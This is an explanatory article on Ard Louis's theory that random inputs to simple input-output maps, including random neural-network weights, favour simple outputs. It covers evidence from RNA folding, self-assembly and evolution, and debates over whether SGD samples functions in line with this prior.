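# Ard Louis on simplicity bias and why deep networks generalize

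## Ard Louis and the rule that simple outputs are more likely

Ard Louis is a theoretical physicist at the University of Oxford. His research group has proposed an explanation for why deep neural networks predict well on data they were not trained on, an old puzzle in machine learning.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes through the training examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. The aim is generalization, meaning accurate prediction on data outside the training set. A model with more adjustable numbers than data points can match the data in many ways, most of which predict poorly on other data. For example, a high-degree polynomial can pass through every point on a graph and swing wildly in between.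 Classical statistics therefore gives a reason to expect such models to overfit, meaning that they match the training data but generalize poorly. Modern networks are overparameterized, with far more weights than training examples, yet they predict well.

In an article for the University of Oxford, Louis explains why physicists are suspicious of such models with a story Freeman Dyson used to tell. Dyson travelled to Chicago to show Enrico Fermi calculations that closely matched Fermi's measurements. When Fermi learned that the model had four free parameters, he recalled John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. The match turned out to be an accident of fitting, as Fermi suspected.

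According to Louis, most functions that fit the training data are complicated and generalize badly, so a learner that chose evenly among them would almost certainly fail. A network that generalizes must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some of these functions over others. Louis's group argues that this bias is largely present before training starts, because most settings of the weights produce simple functions. The argument rests on a more general result about the outputs of a fixed rule given random inputs, which Louis came to from physics and biology.

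Louis is Professor of Theoretical Physics at Oxford's Rudolf Peierls Centre, where his research theme is biological physics, according to the University of Oxford's *Ard Louis* page. He studied at Utrecht, took his doctorate at Cornell, taught theoretical chemistry at Cambridge and held a Royal Society research fellowship from 2002 to 2010, according to FOCL Online's speaker biography, *Ard Louis*. His 1998 and 1999 papers in the University of Oxford list are about metallic hydrogen and mixtures of colloids and polymers. *Self-assembly, modularity and physical complexity* (2009), which he co-wrote, measures a structure's complexity by the smallest set of instructions that makes it assemble itself. He then moved to genotype–phenotype maps, the rules that lead from a genetic sequence to a physical trait, and later to learning theory. He still publishes on both.

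### Kolmogorov complexity and the coding theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, use the example of monkeys typing at random to show how complexity relates to probability. If a monkey types straight onto the page with a keyboard of M keys, any particular text of 1,000 characters has probability 1/M^1000, whether it is a neat pattern or gibberish. If a computer instead runs the keystrokes as a program, the text that repeats "01" 500 times has a probability of at least 1/M^21, because a 21-character program can print it. Typical gibberish becomes hardly any more likely, because no program much shorter than the text itself will print it.

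Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object, so the choice of language matters little when the objects are long.

Leonid Levin made the monkey picture exact in 1974 with his coding theorem. Feed a universal computer (one that can run any program) with coin flips, in a format where no valid program is the beginning of another, and let P(x) be the probability that it prints x. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for x therefore guarantees, on its own, that P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). Levin proved the harder half, that all the longer programs for x together add no more than a constant factor:

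2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

The constant c does not depend on x. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

Ray Solomonoff had studied the same probabilities in the early 1960s because he wanted a general theory of prediction. In Solomonoff induction, a predictor takes every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, weights each by 2^(−length), and forecasts the next symbol from the mixture. Short programs dominate the forecast, which makes the method a precise version of Occam's razor, though no computer can carry it out in full. (Writers on AI alignment later brought it into arguments about scheming.)

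Louis (2019) wrote in *Why the world is simple*, the summary of an Oxford talk, that the theorem "should be much more widely taught in Physics!" Physicists had mostly not used it, for several reasons. No general method can compute K(x). Nobody knows how large the constant is in a given case, and for small objects it could outweigh everything else. A folding molecule is also not a universal computer, so Levin's proof does not apply to it.

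### The 2018 bound

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, carried half of the theorem over to ordinary systems. They consider input–output maps, a term for any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs: the chemistry that folds an RNA sequence into a shape, say, or a set of equations that turns parameter values into a curve. Draw the input at random and let P(x) be the probability of output x. Then, approximately,

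P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

Here K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. Complex outputs are therefore exponentially less likely, a pattern they call simplicity bias.

The proof works by finding a short description for any probable output. Suppose someone hands you the map f and the input size n for free. A few lines of code can then run every possible input through f, count how often each output appears, and list the outputs with their probabilities. The code stays short however long the list gets. With the list in hand, a standard technique (the Shannon–Fano–Elias code) gives each output a label of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short labels. An output that turns up once in 1,024 draws needs about 11 bits. The listing code plus the label is a complete program for x, and K is by definition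 the length of the shortest one, so

K(x | f, n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + constant

where the bar means "given f and n". Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + constant). A probable output cannot be very complex, because its probability already supplies a short way of pointing to it.

The argument up to this point is a theorem, but the remaining steps are less rigorous. If f and n take few bits to describe compared with x, then knowing them barely shortens the description of x, so K(x | f, n) is close to K(x). K can't be computed, so Dingle and colleagues replace it with a measure that can, usually Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in a string. They let the constants a and b absorb the mismatch. They describe the final formula as an ansatz, an educated guess at the right form. They estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible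 outputs by the largest complexity among them, and set b = 0 unless the data support another value.

If a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a complexity of 20 bits has a probability of at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. For an output of 100 bits, the ceiling is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is lower by a factor of roughly 10²⁴. This factor depends strongly on the slope a. With a = 0.32, the value for the RNA map below, the same 80-bit gap lowers the ceiling by a factor of only about fifty million.

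The rule compares the probability of one particular simple output with that of one particular complex output. It doesn't predict that random draws are mostly simple, because there may be vastly more complex outputs. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) counted binary strings of 64 to 640 digits at each level of LZ complexity, using a sampling method that reaches the very rare simple strings. The number of strings grew roughly as 2^K. If a map can produce all these strings and a is near 1, the growing number of complex outputs can cancel the falling probability of each.

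### When it applies

The 2018 paper sets five conditions:

- The map is simple. Its own description must stay short as the inputs and outputs grow.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can take a larger share than others.
- There are many possible outputs. Small systems blur the pattern.
- The map is nonlinear, since a linear map cannot favour any output.
- The outputs are mostly not pseudorandom. A short program prints the digits of π, but a compression algorithm finds no pattern in them and would rate them as complex.

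Dingle and colleagues show the importance of the first condition with a map that breaks it. They filled a 32-by-32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied strings of 32 binary digits by it, and wrote 0 for each negative result and 1 otherwise. The map is strongly biased: fewer than 0.1% of the outputs take up more than half of the inputs. But the probability of an output has nothing to do with its complexity. The 1,024 random entries belong to the map, and they decide which outputs come up often. When the authors instead built each matrix from a single row, shifted by one place at a time, simplicity bias returned, though only for very simple rows. (In a neural network the weights count as the input and not as part of the map, which is how *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) could argue that networks meet the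 conditions.)

The list is a rough guide. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still treats it as an open question which systems will show the effect. The logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory, shows simplicity bias even though it can generate pseudorandom patterns.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound only sets an upper limit on each output's probability, so a map with no bias at all can satisfy it. For example, a map could take a binary string, discard the second half, and scramble the first half with a simple, reversible, nonlinear procedure. This map is short to describe and has many more inputs than outputs, but every output is equally likely. It does not violate the bound, because the bound never drops much below the average probability. The conditions therefore allow a strong bias towards simplicity but do not guarantee one, so we have to measure whether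 a given map has it.

Unlike Levin's theorem, the rule also sets no lower bound on the probability of an individual output, and some simple outputs are very rare. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compare two symmetric shapes of a 15-base RNA strand. Both have an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as likely as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which are chemically hard for RNA to form, and only specially ordered sequences fold into it.

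That last detail holds generally. One can specify an input by naming its output and then giving the input's position among all the inputs that produce that output. If an output is both simple and rare, the name and the position are both short, so all of its inputs must be simple too. Because simple inputs are scarce, the outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to the usual unknown constant. For Δ = 10 that is about 0.2%. Many outputs may lie far below the ceiling, but a random draw will seldom produce one.

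### RNA and other maps

The best-studied case is the folding of RNA. A strand of 55 bases has about 1.3 × 10³³ possible sequences and some 10¹³ possible bonding patterns, far too many to count, so Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences by computer and estimated the probability of each pattern they found. Probability fell with complexity along the predicted line. The other maps in the 2018 paper have little in common with RNA or with each other:

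| Map | Input and output | Share of outputs that take up half the inputs | Slope a |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding, 55 bases | Sequence to bonding pattern | Under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Circadian rhythm model | 15 parameters to the ups and downs of a concentration curve | 2% | 0.31 |
| Financial trading model | Random noise to 40 buy-or-sell signals | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| L-systems (rules for plant growth) | Growth rule to branching tree | 3% | 0.13 |
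| Random matrix | 32 binary digits to 32 binary digits | Under 0.1% | No relation to complexity |

For the first four maps, the authors calculated the slope from the number of outputs and their largest complexity, without fitting it to the observed probabilities. They did fit the height of the line, b, to the data, so they tested the shape of the decline more than the absolute probabilities. The pattern was much less clear for RNA strands of around ten bases.

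### Symmetry in evolution

If random inputs favour simple outputs, then random mutations should favour simple biological forms, even before natural selection acts. Johnston and colleagues argued this in 2022. They analysed 34,287 protein complexes, which are clusters of protein units bound together, and measured each cluster's complexity by the smallest number of distinct binding surfaces needed to build it. Among clusters of six units, the common ones were simple and highly symmetric.

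That alone does not rule out selection, since symmetric clusters might work better. Louis and his colleagues therefore simulated evolution with polyominoes, flat shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles according to a genome. They gave all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles the same fitness. Only 17 of these shapes, little more than a millionth of the total, have fourfold rotational symmetry, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Since all the shapes were equally fit, the symmetric ones took over because mutation kept producing them, a mechanism that Louis and Steffen Schaper had named "the arrival of the frequent" in 2014.

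The evidence from nature is less direct. For RNA strands of 30 bases, the frequency of a shape in a database of natural molecules had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For strands of 100 bases, with shapes described more coarsely, the correlation was 0.92. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 parameters, the natural behaviour was both the simplest found and the most likely to arise by chance. The proteins followed almost the same curve as the polyominoes, but the authors attributed the closeness of the match partly to luck. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, which Louis wrote with Nora Martin and Chico Camargo, extends the finding to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simplified model of bodily development.

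Selection can also favor complexity. Mutations tend to simplify mammalian teeth, as the theory predicts, but teeth have grown more complex in most mammalian lineages, presumably because complex teeth chew better.

### From one shape to the next

Evolution usually mutates an existing genome rather than drawing one from scratch, so Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022) adapted the bound to mutations in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*. The probability that a mutation turns shape x into shape y is at most 2^(−a·K̃(y | x) − b), where K̃(y | x) is the extra information needed to describe y once x is known. They estimate it by compressing x and y together and subtracting the complexity of x alone. The bound is high when y is simple or resembles x, and highest when y is x itself, which may be one reason why so many mutations leave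 the shape unchanged.

That first study covered RNA and protein secondary structure. In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases, including a detailed model of how seal teeth develop. They asked whether transition probabilities fell as conditional complexity rose, whether the ceiling was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and whether the theory predicted its slope. The probabilities fell as expected for 95% of the starting shapes in the circadian model and 92% in the tooth model, but for only 39% of the polyominoes. The authors report that the theory seldom predicted the slope correctly. A lattice model of protein folding showed no simplicity bias under random sampling and gave inconclusive results for mutations. Its output probabilities vary by only one or two orders of magnitude, so there was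 little bias of any kind to explain.

### Self-assembly in three dimensions

The most recent test, from November 2026, again used self-assembly, but on a much larger scale. In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) replaced the flat tiles with cubes whose faces stick together according to programmable rules. They drew a billion rule sets at random from more than 10⁶² possibilities. Only 1.7% reliably built one finite shape, and more than half of those built only a single cube. The others in that 1.7% produced about 200,000 different shapes, and a shape's probability fell roughly exponentially with the information needed to assemble it.

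About 10¹⁴ shapes can be made from 20 cubes, and only one of them has every symmetry of the cube. Roughly 1 in 30 of the rule sets that built a 20-cube shape built that one, which makes it more than a trillion times as common as it would be if all the shapes were equally likely. Symmetry is not quite the same as simplicity, though. A square of four cubes and a straight rod of four cubes have the same symmetry, but the square needs only one type of cube and the rod needs three. Of the seven possible four-cube shapes, the square was the most common and the rod the rarest.

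This is a weaker test than the original claim calls for. Agrawal and colleagues measure the complexity of the rules that build a shape, not of the shape itself. If a shape needs few rules, the rest of the rule set can vary freely, so many rule sets produce that shape. Counting alone would therefore lead one to expect something close to an exponential decline. The 2018 bound is meant to predict probability from the output's appearance, with hardly any knowledge of the map. Dingle and colleagues tried that in 2025 for the flat tiles, describing each polyomino only by which squares of a grid it fills. Simple shapes were still more probable, but the map had only 22 shapes.

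## Why random network weights mostly give simple functions

A neural network is a much larger test case than 22 tile shapes. For a fixed architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, each setting of the weights makes the network compute one function. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to that function. It is an input–output map like RNA folding, with the weights in place of the sequence and the function in place of the shape. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights give the function f.

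A function here is a table of inputs and outputs. Two networks with very different weights compute the same function if they give the same output for every input in the table. In an overparameterized network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions may correspond to far more settings than others.

The map from weights to functions has a short description, which is to put the weights into the network and run every input through it. For n binary inputs, the length of that description grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, while a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis therefore expected the 2018 bound to apply. The bound allows a bias but doesn't guarantee one, so they had to measure the bias.

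### Ten billion random networks

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* uses a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output. The inputs and output are each either 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits describes a function completely. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and Louis and his coauthors checked that the network can produce almost all of them. They drew the weights at random up to 10¹⁰ times and ranked the functions by how often they came up.

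The probability of the function at rank r closely followed a version of Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

Since ln 2^128 is about 88.7, the top function gets about 1.1% of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, it would get 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. According to the formula, the top 2^64 functions take about half of all draws, though they make up only one in every 2 × 10¹⁹ functions. The least likely function would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which gives the reported range of 39 orders of magnitude.

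A probability of 10⁻⁴¹ is too small to measure with ten billion draws, so most of that range is extrapolation. The extrapolation has some indirect support because the formula has no adjustable constants. Its factor ln 2^128 makes the probabilities of all 2^128 functions add up to one. If the same curve had stopped at the ten-billionth function, the top function would have had to account for about 4% of the draws.

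All the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest Boolean formula, or by how often a small change to the input changes the output.

They then tested a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images. With two possible labels for each photograph, there are 2^1000 labelings, far too many to estimate P(f) by counting. Instead, they estimated it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that matches an infinitely wide random network. On ten images of handwritten digits, where counting is still possible, the estimates agreed closely with the frequencies in ten million random networks.

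For the photographs, they drew 250 settings of the weights and measured each labeling's complexity by its critical sample ratio, roughly the share of images that have a very similar image with a different label. Labelings with a higher ratio were less probable. This supports the claim for a more realistic network, but 250 draws cover only the kinds of function that come up often and provide little evidence about the rest.

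### A proof for the simplest network

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, prove that a bias exists for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. It multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Let T be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of its size and of the signs of the other weights, then every value of T from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely.

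Two inputs are enough to see why. Suppose the weights have sizes 3 and 1, and consider the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11:

| Weights | Sums for 00, 01, 10, 11 | T |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +1 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
| +3, −1 | 0, −1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| −3, +1 | 0, 1, −3, −2 | 1 |
| −3, −1 | 0, −1, −3, −4 | 0 |

The four choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different T. This provably works for any number of inputs and almost any sizes of the weights.

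The number of functions varies with T. With seven inputs, only one function has T = 0, so it gets 1/128 of the draws. Seven functions share the 1/128 for T = 1, and far more share the 1/128 for each value of T near 64. A function that nearly always gives the same answer is therefore much more probable, on average, than one whose answers split about evenly. Such functions have low entropy, a measure that is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. They are also fairly simple, since a short formula can list the few exceptions.

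Unlike the 2018 bound, this theorem shows that a bias exists, and it doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. But entropy is a crude measure of complexity. The string 010101… has the highest possible entropy, yet the function it describes just copies the last input. In random samples of perceptrons, the seven most common functions that output 0 and 1 equally often were the seven that copy one input. So among functions with the same entropy, simple ones were also more common. The authors observed this further bias but didn't prove it, and its strength varied with the distribution of weights.

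A perceptron can compute only a small fraction of all Boolean functions. For deeper networks, Louis and his coauthors prove that each extra layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and some conditions on the network's threshold terms. In the limit of very many layers, almost every random network computes either "always 0" or "always 1". These functions are as simple as possible but useless for prediction, so more simplicity bias is not always better.

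### How strong the bias has to be

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, ask how strong a bias toward simplicity must be to offset the growth in the number of functions, which is roughly 2^K at complexity K. If each function has a probability near 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. They measured a nearly flat distribution across complexity levels for ordinary networks.

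A slightly weaker bias would not be enough for random weights to mostly give simple functions. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each complexity K would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions of 120 bits would then together be about a million times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

Earlier studies had shown that networks have a simplicity bias and that they generalize, but not that the bias explains the generalization, because nobody could change the bias by much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change it using tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped curve where ReLU has a sharp bend. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large enough, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. As depth, width and weight size all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs behave like independent coin flips,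 so every function is equally likely.

They compared ten-layer networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 1, before a routine adjustment for layer width, with networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 8. A standard deviation of 1 gives a curve close to Zipf's law, for which the simplest functions are about 4 × 10³⁶ times as probable as the average function. At 8, they estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable. This smaller factor cannot offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity, so random networks with a standard deviation of 8 nearly always compute complex functions.

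The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would get half of the test answers right on average, no better than guessing. Both kinds of network fit the training data perfectly, but on simple targets the chaotic ones predicted much worse. They usually settled on a function more complex than the target, while the ordinary networks usually settled on a simpler one. The gap in accuracy narrowed as the targets became more complex, and for the most complex targets both did badly.

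In a further test, the researchers discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit, the error rose steadily for the learner that chooses evenly. For the ordinary networks, raising it beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because they rarely arrived at the more complex functions it allowed.

Fully connected networks trained on images showed the same trend. With 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they predicted less accurately as the spread of the weights and the number of layers increased. This comparison is weakened because larger starting weights may also change how training proceeds. Results from the seven-input networks partly address this problem. Predictions based only on the random-weight distribution and the data came close to the actual complexity of the trained functions for both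 kinds of network.

They also aim only to explain why overparameterized networks generalize at all, not why one design beats another. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

### Why the average is no better than guessing

No learning method, including a neural network, predicts unseen answers better than a coin flip when averaged over all 2^128 target functions. This is a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the training data give 64 of the 128 answers. The targets that fit those data include every possible combination of the other 64 answers, once each, so any prediction for an unseen input is right for exactly half of these targets.

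A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that networks could score below chance on parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. On most complex functions, accuracy can be only very slightly below chance, because the shortfall is spread over so many of them.

Simplicity bias therefore helps only if the functions people want to learn are simple, which no theorem about networks can establish. The paper cites estimates that MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, vary in about 15 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers each, vary in about 35. The data are thus much simpler than they could be.

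### Disputes over the measure of complexity

Computing a function's LZ complexity requires writing the function as a string, with the inputs in some order. Scrambling that order would give the same function a different score. Louis and his coauthors reply that a scrambled order takes many bits to describe, and a proper measure of complexity would have to count them.

Continuous inputs are harder to deal with. Critics point out that images and sounds can be nearly the same as one another, and that a finite list of inputs need not preserve the distances between them. Yet much of a network's success may come from giving similar answers to similar inputs. On this view, the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to smoothness than to having a short program. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the low-entropy paper, replied that the discrete measures are only a proxy. He expects the ideal measure to give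 similar results, since several quite different measures already do. Experiments that count functions also need a finite set of them.

The critics answered that complexity measures that agree on Boolean functions can disagree on continuous ones. The critical sample ratio partly answers this objection, because it depends on the distance between images and shows the same trend. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no one who had compared different complexity measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

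Networks also do badly on some functions that very short programs can compute, and Skalse himself gave examples. A fully connected network trained on the identity function, which returns a string of bits unchanged, will not reliably copy even numbers if it has only seen odd ones. Recognizing palindromes is also hard for such a network. A program can state the rule "output bit n equals input bit n" once and apply it to every bit, but the network has no compact way to represent that rule.

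In a smaller example with five inputs, the string 1001 repeated eight times describes a function that indicates whether the last two inputs are equal. None of 10⁸ random networks produced it. This result, like the rare symmetric RNA shape, is consistent with the 2018 bound, but the bound doesn't help someone who needs a network to learn such a function. The evidence supports a bias towards some of the functions with short programs, and the architecture helps determine which ones. Skalse has described much of the work on new architectures as an effort to let networks "see" more of these functions.

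Another complaint is that the bound may explain very little. Its proof relies on giving probable outputs short labels, so the claim that probable functions are simple seems to mean that they are compressible, which would be true of many learning methods. Skalse agreed that the argument is general and does not identify the mechanism. He regards it as a reason not to be surprised by the bias, and noted that the argument requires an overparameterized model, a map with a short description and some initial bias.

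The complaint is a good objection to the proof but a weaker one to the experiments. LZ complexity is calculated from the string of outputs alone, so the definitions don't guarantee that it tracks P(f), and it didn't in the 2018 paper's random-matrix map.

### Another meaning of simplicity bias

Harshay Shah and colleagues use "simplicity bias" for a different effect in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They mean that a trained network relies on the simplest useful feature of its inputs and ignores others that would work better. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which either of two coordinates can separate the classes. One coordinate needs a single cut, while the other needs two because the classes alternate in three slabs along it. Networks used the first coordinate even when it left a narrower gap between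 the classes, which means a smaller change to the input can flip the classification.

Louis's simplicity bias concerns how random weights are distributed over whole functions, and it helps to explain why networks succeed on new data of the same kind as their training data. Shah uses the term for a bias in which feature a trained network uses, which helps to explain failure when conditions change. The two are compatible, because Louis's account would predict a high P(f) for a shortcut that fits all the training data and is simpler than the intended rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that too much simplicity can be a problem but class it as a second-order effect, separate from the question of why networks generalize at all.

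Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect shortcuts to the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression, where the total length is a fixed number of bits to describe a rule plus some bits for each example that the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose that a rule for recognizing a water bird by its body takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one that uses the water behind it, but needs 0.1 fewer bits per example. The body rule then has the shorter total once there are more than 10,000 examples.

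With still more data, the network could instead learn a complicated rule that exploits quirks of the places where the pictures were taken, and that rule would fail on pictures taken elsewhere. The authors tested this idea on handwritten digits with added colors and watermarks, and report that networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. A preference for simple rules can therefore cause shortcuts or prevent them, depending on how much data there is.

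### Transformers and other designs

The experiments with random Boolean functions used small, fully connected networks, while today's language models are transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) surveys evidence that transformers have a simplicity bias too. One study found that the bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. Another found that transformers similar to the language model BERT learn simple functions first.

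*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a version of the claim for random weights. It uses sensitivity, the number of single-symbol changes to an input that would change the output. For long enough inputs, a random transformer is certain to compute a function with at least one input that has zero sensitivity.

FIRST, which reports the first symbol of its input, is not such a function, because changing that symbol always changes the answer. The theory therefore predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn it, yet they learn it at the input lengths people use. FIRST also has an extremely short program, so low sensitivity and low Kolmogorov complexity are different properties.

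The bias can be a disadvantage. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work showing that transformers are so strongly biased towards simple functions that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the bias depends on design choices, above all on the activation function, the rule (such as ReLU or tanh) that each unit applies to its input. It concludes that simplicity works very well on average but is not best for every task.

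All the measurements of P(f) describe networks before training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats architecture and random starting weights as real sources of bias, and examines whether any bias from the starting weights is still visible after training.

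## Whether training follows this bias, and how much generalization it explains

A bias in random weights explains why trained networks generalize only if training preserves it. SGD starts from one random setting of the weights and adjusts them to reduce the training loss, so it could end up at functions that random sampling almost never produces. Louis's account therefore also requires that, among the functions that fit the training data, SGD finds each one with probability roughly proportional to P(f), the probability that random weights produce it.

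The benchmark for this claim is the posterior over functions, which is the prior P(f) restricted to functions that get every training example right and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one of these functions was a thousand times as likely as another under the prior, it still is under the posterior. One could sample from the posterior by drawing random weights and keeping only the settings that fit all the data, but with thousands of images this would take impossibly long.

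In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Louis and his coauthors made the claim an explicit assumption and checked it on their seven-input network. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. Plain SGD never reached zero training error on this task, so they used two variants of it.

### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training from a million random starts, stopping each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 other images. There are 2^100 possible sets of answers,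 about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and they estimated how likely SGD is to find each one by counting how often it appeared.

To estimate the posterior, they drew another million functions from the Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide version of the network. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of a function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability across all functions that fit the data is about 10⁻³⁰. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

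Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews and a small network on radar data. They also found it with four other optimizers. The agreement improved as they increased the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. They concluded that the untrained network supplies most of the inductive bias and that the optimizer adds second-order effects. These effects can still be large in practice. With the Adam optimizer, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

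Their heuristic explanation for the match is that some functions fill a vastly larger region of the space of weights than others, so SGD will probably reach the larger regions from more starting points. Louis had made a similar argument about evolution, that evolutionary search tends to find the common shapes first.

On this reasoning, the match should weaken when the regions differ less in size, and it did weaken when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. The average error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but 24.3% of the training runs.

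### Doubts about the match

One objection is that the plots' logarithmic axes make wide scatter look small. The reply is that a factor of ten is tiny compared with thirty orders of magnitude. This is a good answer to why networks beat chance at all, but a weaker answer to how accurate they are, because tenfold shifts among the few leading functions can change the error rate considerably.

The 913 shared functions are also not independent tests. At an error rate below 2%, each function is effectively a short list of misclassified images, and Mingard and colleagues report that they could estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error rates on individual images. Two learners that tend to misclassify the same few digits will therefore agree on hundreds of functions. Still, similar accuracy does not guarantee a match. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in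 an infinitely wide network, had an error of 1.69%, but the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

The Gaussian-process estimate also has limitations. The researchers could sample the posterior directly when they trained with squared error, but they needed a further approximation for cross-entropy, the more common measure of error in classification, and the match was looser. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the estimate requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. But Mingard and colleagues trained finite networks, so their comparison does test whether the difference in width matters, at least on easy tasks.

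Finally, a million runs reveal only the functions that SGD finds fairly often, so the claim that SGD avoids high-error functions as strongly as the posterior does is only a conjecture. Doubling the number of test images would require roughly squaring the number of runs. Testing on 100 more digits from the same collection would not show how the networks treat unusual inputs.

### Guessing weights until they fit

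The main rival explanation is that gradient descent itself tends to find solutions that generalize, an effect called implicit bias. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the belief that this bias is a key factor in generalization. Theorists have proved what the bias is in some simple cases. For example, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

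Louis's group replies that gradient descent on the full data set, without SGD's random batches, generalizes to within a few percent of SGD. This rules out random batches as the main cause of generalization. Gradient descent itself could still be the main cause, so a stricter test removes the gradients too.

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried "guess and check", which means drawing random weights until a setting fits the training data. They reported that the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions fill more of the space of weights than bad ones.

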